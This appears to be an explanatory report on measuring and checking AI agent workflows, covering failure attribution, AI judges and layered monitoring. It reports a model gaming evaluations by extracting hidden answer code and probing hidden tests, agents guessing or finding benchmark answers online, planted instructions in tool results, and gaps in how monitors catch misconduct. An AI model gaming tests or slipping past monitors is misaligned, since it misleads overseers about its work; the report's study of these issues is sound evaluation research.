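In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated faulty successes.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

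| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours (95% range: 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% range: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The range around 71 hours is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest figure is well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. An organisation that looked only at outcomes would have arrived at that figure, because it would have counted the cheating as success.

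The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, may also be wrong. It could be too low, because the model may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make the figure too high. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other evidence that included benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

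Strict grading can also penalise correct behaviour. According to Anthropic, some of METR's earlier tasks told models to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than those that ignored them.

### When the measure becomes a target

People rewarded for raising a number tend to find ways to do so without improving what it was meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

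Suppose the matching agent can't find a valid order for 5% of invoices and sends those invoices, 150 a month, to a clerk. If managers count these as failures and press the team to raise the success rate, the team can tell the agent to return the closest order it finds instead. The 150 failures then disappear from the chart without anyone lying, but the company starts matching invoices to expired orders.

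Benchmarks can create the same pressure. In AssistantBench, agents do research tasks on the web and are instructed not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents could score higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes lost points for withholding an answer after finding the right information. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. A company that chose its agent by this score alone could end up with the one most willing to guess, which would be a poor choice for approving payments.

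The problem can spread through training. Sahoo and colleagues note that developers often train coding agents on earlier runs selected only because they passed. Those agents are then trained to imitate Lucky Passes just as much as careful work.

The software company that He and colleagues studied made merged pull requests a target, and its merge and revert rates stayed fairly steady. How reassuring those steady rates are depends on what a merge measures.

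### What merge counts can and cannot capture

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether the better model had made a difference, comparing 297 Fable 5 users on public GitHub with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

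Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% range −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary model upgrades, after which the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Neither change was statistically significant. The number of pull requests merged per week didn't clearly change after upgrades either.

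Hua favours the explanation that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do. Another explanation is that the merge rate was already too high to rise much. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests, and 84% of these developers merged every one. Hua therefore looked at measures with more room to rise, such as the share of pull requests merged within an hour, which started at about 75%. That share didn't change either, which supports the first explanation, although merging work faster doesn't necessarily mean the work is better.

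The larger difficulty is that developers usually decide for themselves whether to merge their work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. As Hua says, such a merge shows that the developer considered the work finished, not that the code was good. If a better model's advantage appears mainly when someone else reviews the code, the study's figures would understate it.

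Merges also don't show how hard a task was or how much time the developer saved. Hua still regards them as the best public sign that a developer thought the code worth keeping, and they come from real work that people chose for themselves.

Reverts add little because they are so rare. Developers reverted 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days, or 0.3%, and the rate was the same for both models. This measure misses fixes made without a revert. Delay also distorts it, because Hua collected the data for the last two upgrades before the full 30 days had passed. That may explain part of the apparent improvement around the five upgrades, when developers reverted 16 pull requests from the week before and only two from the week after.

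Merge rates are also hard to compare across agents. In pull requests that Hua pooled from seven days in July and August, developers merged those naming Opus 4.8 about 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming the higher-scoring Fable 5. Within the same developer and repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Merge outcomes for the same developer's pull requests had a correlation of 0.42, so a comparison across developers largely reflects who chose which model and how readily they merge. An accounts department would have the same problem if it compared an agent that handled regular suppliers with one that handled disputed bills.

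## How can the step that broke a failed workflow be found?

When the company discovers that it overpaid for the air filters, it knows which run failed but not which of the five agents to repair. Researchers call finding the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. People can do this by hand, but slowly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failed runs. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

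### What a trace has to contain

If the company had stored only what each agent produced, an investigator could read the whole record of the air-filter run without seeing anything wrong. She needs several other things:

| Part of the trace | Question it answers about the air filters |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full input | Had anyone told the matching agent to reject expired orders? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the search return both orders or only the old one? |
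| Versions of the model, instructions and data | Did the fault begin with a recent change? |
| Links between agents | Which message gave the price agent its $14? |

The links matter because the evidence about one step is often in another agent's records. As *CoLFA* (2026) points out, nobody can tell whether an agent made a mistake without knowing what it was asked to do and what it received.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing parts of a trace matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, two that answer research questions and one that fixes software bugs, and experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. An AI agent then tried to identify both from the traces. With full traces, it named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the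 system description, leaving only the outputs, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Removing only the inputs cut step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the description cut it to 23%.

A company can record its agents' inputs without rebuilding the agents. Chen and colleagues routed every request to the language model through a small program that logged the request and the reply. However, agents built with different tools tend to record things differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many software teams already use for monitoring, publishes naming conventions for generative AI. Under these conventions, each model call, tool call or agent invocation becomes a *span*, an entry with its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. An investigator can follow these identifiers from the payment back to the search. But the conventions have treated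 the text of prompts and responses as optional, because it is often bulky or private, so a company could follow them and still have no record of the inputs.

The chain of identifiers can also break where work passes between vendors. If the matching agent runs in one vendor's accounting software and the payment agent in a bank's system, each vendor holds part of the trace, and the company may see only the outputs. Unless both systems pass along the same identifier, someone has to piece the run together from invoice numbers and times.

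Inputs take up much more space than outputs because each input usually repeats most of what came before. Suppose a run has 30 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 4 kilobytes of text. The outputs total 120 kilobytes and the inputs nearly 2 megabytes. At 20,000 runs a day, that is about 1.1 terabytes a month. Raw storage for each month of traces costs perhaps $30 a month, though services that index traces for searching usually charge far more. Storing each message once and referring back to it would cut the volume by more than 90%.

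The company could save more by keeping full traces only for failed runs, but it doesn't know which runs have failed until someone finds the errors. It would have to keep every full trace for at least six weeks, which is how long the overpayment took to appear.

Full traces also contain sensitive material, such as customers' details. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive fields with redacted text or hashes, which are codes computed from the original text. Hashes would let an investigator check whether two agents received the same order, but not whether the order had expired.

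### Which step counts as responsible?

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake a *decisive error* if correcting it alone would have made the failed run succeed. They imagine replacing the agent's wrong action with the right one, keeping the earlier steps the same and letting the later steps follow from the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. A run can still recover from a mistake that a later agent is supposed to catch, so if that agent misses it, they blame that agent rather than the one that made the mistake.

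In the original air-filter run, the matching agent is at fault under both definitions, because no later agent was assigned to check whether the order was still in force. Suppose instead that the approval agent had been told to check the expiry date but approved the invoice without doing so. The matching agent still made the earliest decisive error, because choosing the current order would have prevented the overpayment. But failure became inevitable only when the approval agent signed off. An engineer would repair the search if she blamed the matching agent, or the expiry check if she blamed the approval agent. The company probably needs both repairs, since a working expiry check would also catch old orders that get through for other reasons.

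"Inevitable" is hard to apply literally. Agents vary in what they do, so one of them might notice almost any mistake before the money goes out. The definition becomes usable if someone has written down which agent was supposed to check what.

Some failures have two causes, and correcting only one does not prevent the failure. Suppose the matching agent picks the expired order and the price agent mistakenly compares the invoice price with itself. If only the matching agent were corrected, it would find the $12 order, but the price agent would still compare $14 with $14. Correcting only the price agent would not help either, because the expired order also lists $14. Zhang and colleagues' definition can still identify the matching agent as the cause, because it assumes that the later steps go right once the earlier one does, but an engineer who repaired only that agent would see no improvement.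 *ASCon* (2026) allows one failure to have several faulty agents and steps.

Experts also disagree about what an agent should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 failed runs to three experienced AI engineers, who could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so they blame different steps.

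Even an agreed label may point to a minor mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) discusses a run from Zhang and colleagues' data in which the label marks step 4, where a web-browsing agent collected only a page of search results. At steps 11 and 15, the agent was still repeating the same useless actions despite receiving better instructions. An engineer would probably gain more by fixing that repetition than by improving the first search.

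### Reading the trace

The simplest automated method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which agent and step caused the failure. The whole trace can show how an early choice affected the result, which helps the model identify the agent, but the model may miss a detail if the trace is long.

Another method is to show the model one step at a time and stop when it flags one as the error. The model can examine each step closely, but it has to judge the step without seeing what happened next, so it might flag a misread quantity that a later agent corrected. This method also uses more computation, because the model rereads the growing history at every step.

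A compromise is to have the model decide which half of the trace contains the error, then keep halving that part until one step remains. A trace of 30 steps takes about five decisions. One wrong decision makes the search miss the faulty step, so if each were right 80% of the time, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on the longer traces in their data, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also tried a combination in which the model reads the whole trace to choose an agent, then checks only that agent's steps.

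| Method | Tokens used | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Whole trace, then one agent's steps | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Random guessing would have found the right agent 12% of the time and the right step about 4% of the time. Reading the whole trace at once therefore helped identify the agent but was no better than chance at finding the exact step. It still narrowed the search, because the chosen step was within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of cases.

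### Replaying a run with one step corrected

Reading a finished trace can suggest why a workflow failed, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that it can't separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. To test a suspected error, they want researchers to return to the moment before it, change only that error, and let the agents continue.

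In the air filter example, an engineer would restore the run to the point where the matching agent had its search results, give it the current order, and see whether the price agent now detected the $2 difference. If the company still paid $2,800, there must be another fault, such as a price agent that compares the invoice with itself.

Agents don't behave identically every time, so one successful replay proves little. If the matching agent picks the expired order only half the time, about half the replays will succeed even without the correction. The engineer has to replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it, then compare the success rates. She also needs a copy of the company's systems in which the payment agent can't send real money.

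The copy has to match the original closely, because even a small omission can change how the run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment, with a fixed list of actions in place of an AI model. Tools in the simulation failed at random, and the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

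Neither comparing the restored copies nor checking the final result would have revealed the problem, because the copies all agreed with one another and the result was the same in every case. An accounts department could easily have a similar problem if an engineer replays an August invoice in October. The search may return October's orders, and the error may disappear for reasons unrelated to her correction.

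Full replays can also be long and expensive. Chen and colleagues used a shorter version. An AI agent proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each to steer the system away from the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The gain is small, but stopping after three steps tests only whether the agent's behaviour improves over those steps, not whether the task eventually succeeds.

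### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

An organisation that runs the same workflow thousands of times can also look for steps that are more common in failed runs. Suppose 60 of the month's 3,000 payments are wrong. The matching agent used an expired order in 45 of the 60 failed runs (75%) but in only 15 of the 2,940 successful ones (0.5%), where the payment was still right because the price had not changed. The use of expired orders is therefore a strong candidate for the cause. If the agent searched twice in about 80% of both groups, the second search is probably irrelevant.

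This comparison needs no language model if the traces record order dates and searches in a consistent form. But it needs many similar runs with known outcomes, and many of the failures may not have surfaced yet. It also finds only associations, which may not be causal. If one supplier renews its orders often and also sends badly scanned invoices, expired orders could be associated with failures that the bad scans caused.

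Counting only failures is even worse. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a safety benchmark in which an attacker plants harmful instructions in material that an agent reads. About 85% of the successful attacks they could classify arrived through responses from online services, but the benchmark used that route in about 85% of the classified tasks. The figure may therefore reflect only the design of the test, not any special danger in those responses.

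A company without enough comparable runs can produce them by repeating one failed task many times, though each comparison requires a complete new run. Chen and colleagues describe a method called FAMAS that compares repeated runs, but they couldn't reproduce its published results.

### How accurate is automated attribution?

Zhang and colleagues labelled 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems to create a dataset called *Who&When*. The best average scores in 2025 were 53.5% for finding the responsible agent, achieved by reading the whole trace, and 14.2% for finding the step, achieved by reading one step at a time. These averages give short and long traces equal weight. On the same basis, guessing would have found the right step about 12% of the time, only slightly less often than the best method. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored nearly zero.

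Later that year, *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small model trained for attribution beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce the method's published performance and had no released code to work from.

Some of the models' apparent errors may come from the labels. *DoVer* (2025) found that uncertainty in the Who&When labels was a major reason why models' answers didn't match them. Going further, In and colleagues blame the low scores on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. They asked models to rank suspect steps and compared the rankings with their experts' votes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. Claude's rankings were clearly better than chance, but they differed enough from the experts' votes that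 weaknesses in the models, as well as in the labels, could contribute to the low scores.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that missing inputs were also part of the problem. They mostly tested GPT-4o, an old model by then, and even with full traces it found the right step less than a third of the time. Early errors were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, which often explored and replanned before an initial mistake became visible. Step accuracy for that system was 8% for errors in the first third of the run, compared with 52% for errors in the last third.

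Newer models do much better on the original dataset. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 identified the right step in 50.8% of short traces, which average about 9 steps, and 35.7% of long ones, which average about 29. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better on short traces (52.4%), as did the older Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones (39.3%).

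These percentages appear to come from test sets of only 63 short traces and 28 long ones. If so, each of those differences is a single trace, and Opus 5's true rate on long traces could be from about 20% to 55%. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen parts of it during training. The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, but an engineer who relied on Opus 5 for a long trace would still probably start with the wrong step. Opus 5 was much better at naming the agent at fault, getting 82% right on long traces.

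Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as it processes each step and score how likely that step is to have caused the failure. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short traces, while the best way of asking the model found it in 14.3%. On long traces, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

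Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap as knowledge that the models fail to express. But part of the gap may come from the labels, because the probes learned from labelled traces and the models didn't. A probe can learn what labelled errors usually look like in this dataset even if the model hasn't identified what went wrong. The researchers also tested probes only on small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Companies that rent a closed model can't normally read its internal activity, and they may do as well by asking a stronger model.

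Training on labels has already misled researchers elsewhere. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original dataset, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they knew which step was responsible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one group of these runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that chose the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time.

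Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3, which were not trained on the labels, started at 56% to 59% and fell by at most 9 points. A company that breaks its own workflows on purpose to train a model to find errors should therefore test that model on failures that happened naturally.

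Xu and Gao found a similar difference on another benchmark. A simple classifier that used only the words in each step matched GPT-4.1's overall accuracy of 50.3%, but on the 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the classifier 20%.

Most of these runs come from web research, software, mathematics or text games. Failures in invoice processing may be easier to trace because the steps are more regular and an accounts department can usually work out the right payment. But Chen and colleagues found that attribution got worse when the model didn't have the correct answer to the task, and the department may not know the right payment when it starts investigating.

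### What kinds of mistake cause failures?

To decide what to change, an engineer needs to know why a run broke as well as where. The best-known classification of causes is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the taxonomy has now been used to classify 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks.

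The $400 overpayment could belong in any of the three groups, or in all three at once. If nobody told the matching agent to reject expired orders, the instructions were at fault. If the matching agent found both orders but mentioned only one to the price agent, it withheld information. If the approval agent skipped the expiry check, the checking was inadequate.

People can apply MAST's categories consistently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports agreement between annotators of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But a consistently applied label doesn't necessarily identify the cause of a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's creators often found verification failures in successful runs too. *Maat* (2026) also warns that the categories' percentages changed between versions of the taxonomy.

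Later researchers have adapted the categories to particular systems. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, which derives categories from an organisation's own traces, including some specific to an agent's role or the type of work. For the invoice workflow, the category "used an expired order" would be more helpful than "inadequate verification".

MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations and keep private records. Some of MAST's categories, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise there, while other failures occur only because the agents serve different parties. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiating a price could both follow their instructions and still disagree about which order applies.

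Failures in live systems may look different from those in MAST, which comes from benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong or unfinished answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* studied incidents that set off no alarms in a live system and that people discovered hours or months later. The overpayment is closer to these incidents because every agent reported success.

### Sorting hundreds of failures

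With a large fleet, carefully tracing each failure to the step that caused it becomes impractical. If 1% of 20,000 daily runs fail, diagnosing the 200 failures by hand at 27 minutes each would take about 90 hours, more than ten reviewers could do in a working day. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in August 2026, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

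Automated reading is much cheaper, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. At the token counts Zhang and colleagues measured and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading each of the 200 traces in a single pass would cost about $17 in total, and their most expensive method would cost about $150.

Imperfect attributions can still be useful when combined across many runs. On the long traces in Who&When, all three basic methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This works as long as the mistakes are spread fairly evenly. If a model tends to blame whichever agent reports the error, the totals will have the same bias, however many traces it analyses.

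Failures with an obvious cause can be sorted out first. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a search service that timed out whatever the agents asked. The researchers removed the runs that had failed only for that reason. A company could do the same with a simple search for error messages, then repair the service once instead of investigating each run.

Grouping the remaining failures by cause is more useful than grouping them by symptom. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of two agents that complete a calculation but forget to save the result, which one should have saved as a spreadsheet and the other in a different format. The tasks look unrelated, but the agents have made the same mistake. If a third agent tries to save its file but fails, the file is also missing, but the repair is different.

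ProbeAgent derived 536 descriptions of failure types from 1,244 explained failures across 22 agent configurations. That is only about two failures per description, so grouping failures by type would save only a modest amount of work. Grouping should save more work in a fleet with a few shared workflows, because many of its failures will repeat.

For the invoices, one group might contain every overpayment on an expired order, whatever the supplier. Overpayments caused by misread quantities would look the same in the accounts but belong in another group. An engineer could replay a few runs from each group to diagnose them, repair the suspected cause, and rerun the rest of the group in a test copy of the system. Any invoice that still produced the wrong payment would need a closer look, either because it belonged in a different group or because its run had a second fault.

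## Can AI systems check the work of other agents?

Sorting failures helps only with those that someone has noticed. To find the others, a company with 20,000 runs a day needs an automated way to check each run. It can use a fixed test, which applies a rule written in advance, or an *AI judge*, a language model that reads some or all of the trace and decides whether the work is acceptable.

### Fixed tests and AI judges

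Fixed tests can cheaply check whether a program compiles or the lines of an invoice add up to the total, and they give the same answer every time. But they can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. AI judges are better at assessing work that has many acceptable answers, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same work, and need to be calibrated against people's judgements.

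Most jobs need both. Anthropic's examples from software, customer service and research all combine them, and invoices divide up in much the same way:

| Work | A fixed test can settle | An AI judge or a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does it compile and pass its tests? | Is it clear and well organised? |
| Invoices | Do the lines add up? Was the order in force on the invoice date? | Does a handwritten delivery note explain a missing box? |
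| Customer service | Does the refund exist in the database, and is it within the limit? | Did the agent explain the decision clearly? |
| Research | Does a revenue figure match the published accounts? | Do the sources support the argument, and does it cover the main points? |

A one-line check comparing two dates would have prevented the $400 overpayment, if someone had thought to write it. An AI judge is appealing because it might flag the expired order without needing a rule about expiry dates.

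Evidence from customer service suggests that an AI judge can be very consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes 2,160 simulated conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents could change an airline's or a shop's records. When an AI judge read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database on only 56.2% of conversations, not much better than tossing a coin.

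Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database against policy. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

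A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The rule had a large advantage because the benchmark specified whether to expect a change. In a live service, deciding whether a customer may cancel is usually the hard part. The result is a good reason for companies to write down the expected outcome wherever they can know it, but given that advantage and only 11 cases, it doesn't show that simple rules beat judges everywhere else.

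### What the judge gets to see

A judge that reads only the material it is given can't look for missing evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on AI judges, treats this weakness as central. If the search returned only the expired order, such a judge couldn't tell from the trace that a newer one existed. The survey describes judges that are themselves agents and carry out their own checks before giving a verdict. One of these could look for the current order, but it would need to search elsewhere, such as in the folder of signed contracts, because the matching agent's search tool might return the expired order again.

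Giving a judge more material can also make its decisions worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether a coding agent may run a command. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the check to make a bad decision, and left out the tool results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When the engineers included both, the check did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

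The same design would not work for the air filters, because the expiry date appears only in a tool result. Checking for correct answers depends on evidence that checking for dangerous actions often doesn't need, so a company that wants both checks probably needs two judges.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 1% of the day's 20,000 runs are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of the wrong runs and 5% of the correct ones. It catches 180 of the 200 wrong runs and misses 20. It also flags 990 of the 19,800 correct runs. Staff receive 1,170 alerts, of which 15% are for runs that are actually wrong. Checking every alert at six minutes each would take 117 hours, but the ten reviewers have 80 hours between them.

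More accurate agents barely reduce this workload. If only 0.1% of runs were wrong, the judge would still raise 1,017 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them would flag runs that were actually wrong. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 98 alerts out of 100 are likely to stop looking closely.

The false-positive rate affects the reviewers' workload far more than the sensitivity does. Halving it to 2.5% would remove 495 alerts a day. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 95% would catch ten more errors, which may be worth more money, but it would not shorten the queue.

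### Checking in layers

The usual approach is to run a check that takes little compute on everything, run one that takes more compute on whatever the first check flags, and send people the cases that remain. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the second check removes most of them before anyone reads them.

Anthropic's check on agents' commands has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and the second, which is slower, reasons about the commands that the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

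If a pair of judges had the same rates on the company's 20,000 runs, the results would be:

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught, out of 200 | 187 | 166 |
| Good runs flagged, out of 19,800 | 1,683 | 79 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 10% | 68% |

With both checks, the reviewers could read all 245 alerts in about 25 hours and still have time for about 550 unflagged runs, but 34 bad runs a day would get through instead of 13. A second check of this kind can only clear runs that the first, cheaper check flagged, so it can't catch errors that the first one missed.

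These rates are for computer commands and may not carry over to invoices. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

A check that blocks work also needs testing. Im added three safeguards to the simulated agents, including one that examined the evidence before any change to the database. The safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs Im traced, they turned down valid requests because they read a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

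### What layered checking costs

Anthropic has published cost figures for another set of checks, the filters that screen its models' conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7%. A more accurate filter that read each request together with its answer needed 50% more computing power again. Anthropic then added a first screen that needs very little computing power and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate filter, which cut the overhead to about 1%.

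The figures are good evidence that layers save money, but they don't measure how well an AI judge finds a wrong payment. Companies that rent a closed model probably couldn't save as much, because the cheap screen needs access to the model's internal activity.

A company might pay $0.002 for each quick check and $0.20 for each thorough one. Thorough checks on all 20,000 runs would cost $4,000 a day. Quick checks on all of them, followed by thorough checks on the 1,870 flagged runs, would cost $414. Paying people $40 an hour to read the last 245 alerts would cost about $980, more than both automated stages together.

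### How common AI judges are

AI judges were already common in late 2025, usually alongside people. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, conducted from July to October that year, 74% of teams with deployed agents relied on human checks, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. Teams could choose more than one answer, and 39% combined judges with people. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the true share using judges could be from about 35% to 68%.

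LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey received 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. It put the use of human review at 59.8% and of AI judges at 53.3%. LangChain sells tools for building and testing agents, and 63% of the respondents worked in technology. 89% had some way of observing what their agents did, but only 37% evaluated agents' work while it was live, so at least half were observing their agents without evaluating their live work.

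Smaller firms may do less checking. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies with ties to one start-up accelerator. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging their agents' output, and a third relied solely on people inspecting a small set of sample cases.

Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that used AI judges also had people check the work. In some teams, including one whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval, the judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-confidence responses, and staff check a random sample of the rest. The random checks are needed to catch errors that look normal, such as the air-filter overpayment.

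Pan and colleagues attribute the reliance on people partly to the kind of work agents do. Coding agents get quick feedback from compilers and tests, but most other agents have no fast, automatic way to detect errors. Companies are therefore most tempted to use AI judges for work where they have the least to check those judges against.

### What OpenAI's monitoring can and can't establish

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. An AI monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined 99.9% of the traffic and had covered tens of millions of runs. It sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one for every 10,000 runs. The monitor could read everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning.

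Such a low alert rate shows that people can oversee a very large fleet without getting more alerts than they can handle, at least when the monitor looks for misconduct rather than ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show how much misconduct the monitor missed. The unmonitored 0.1% also came mostly from unusual or local set-ups, where agents may behave differently.

OpenAI's evidence about missed cases was that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. This is a useful minimum test, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, and a monitor probably finds those cases easy too. The test therefore may not show how often the monitor misses cases that are harder to notice.

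Suppose 100 runs involve misconduct and only 40 of them leave obvious damage. Employees report ten of those 40. If the monitor flags all 40 and none of the other 60, it catches every reported run but misses 60% of the misconduct. Even if the ten reports were a random sample of all the misconduct, catching all ten would only rule out miss rates above about 26%.

A more demanding test would plant cases of misconduct, including subtle ones, and count how many the monitor flags. How well the result predicted the monitor's performance in real use would still depend on whether real misconduct resembled the planted cases.

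### Correcting the judge's count

An organisation that wants to know its error rate can't take it from the number of alerts. In the example with one judge, the judge flagged 5.85% of runs although only 1% were wrong. If people label a sample of runs as right or wrong, the company can compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, estimate the judge's sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *p*, and work back from the share of runs flagged, *q*, to the true error rate *f*:

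f = (q − p) ÷ (s − p)

Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 1%.

When errors are rare, most alerts are false, and a small mistake in *p* changes the formula's answer a great deal. If the false-positive rate were 4%, the same 5.85% would mean about 2.2% of runs were wrong. Measuring *p* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled runs known to be correct.

Sampling the flagged and unflagged runs separately is often easier. The ten reviewers can check 800 runs a day, so they might take 300 of the 1,170 flagged runs and 500 of the 18,830 unflagged ones. They would find about 46 errors in the flagged sample, which suggests about 180 among all the flagged runs. In the unflagged sample they would usually find one error or none, which is too few to estimate that day's total. After ten days they would have checked 5,000 unflagged runs and found about five errors, which suggests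 about 19 a day among all the unflagged runs.

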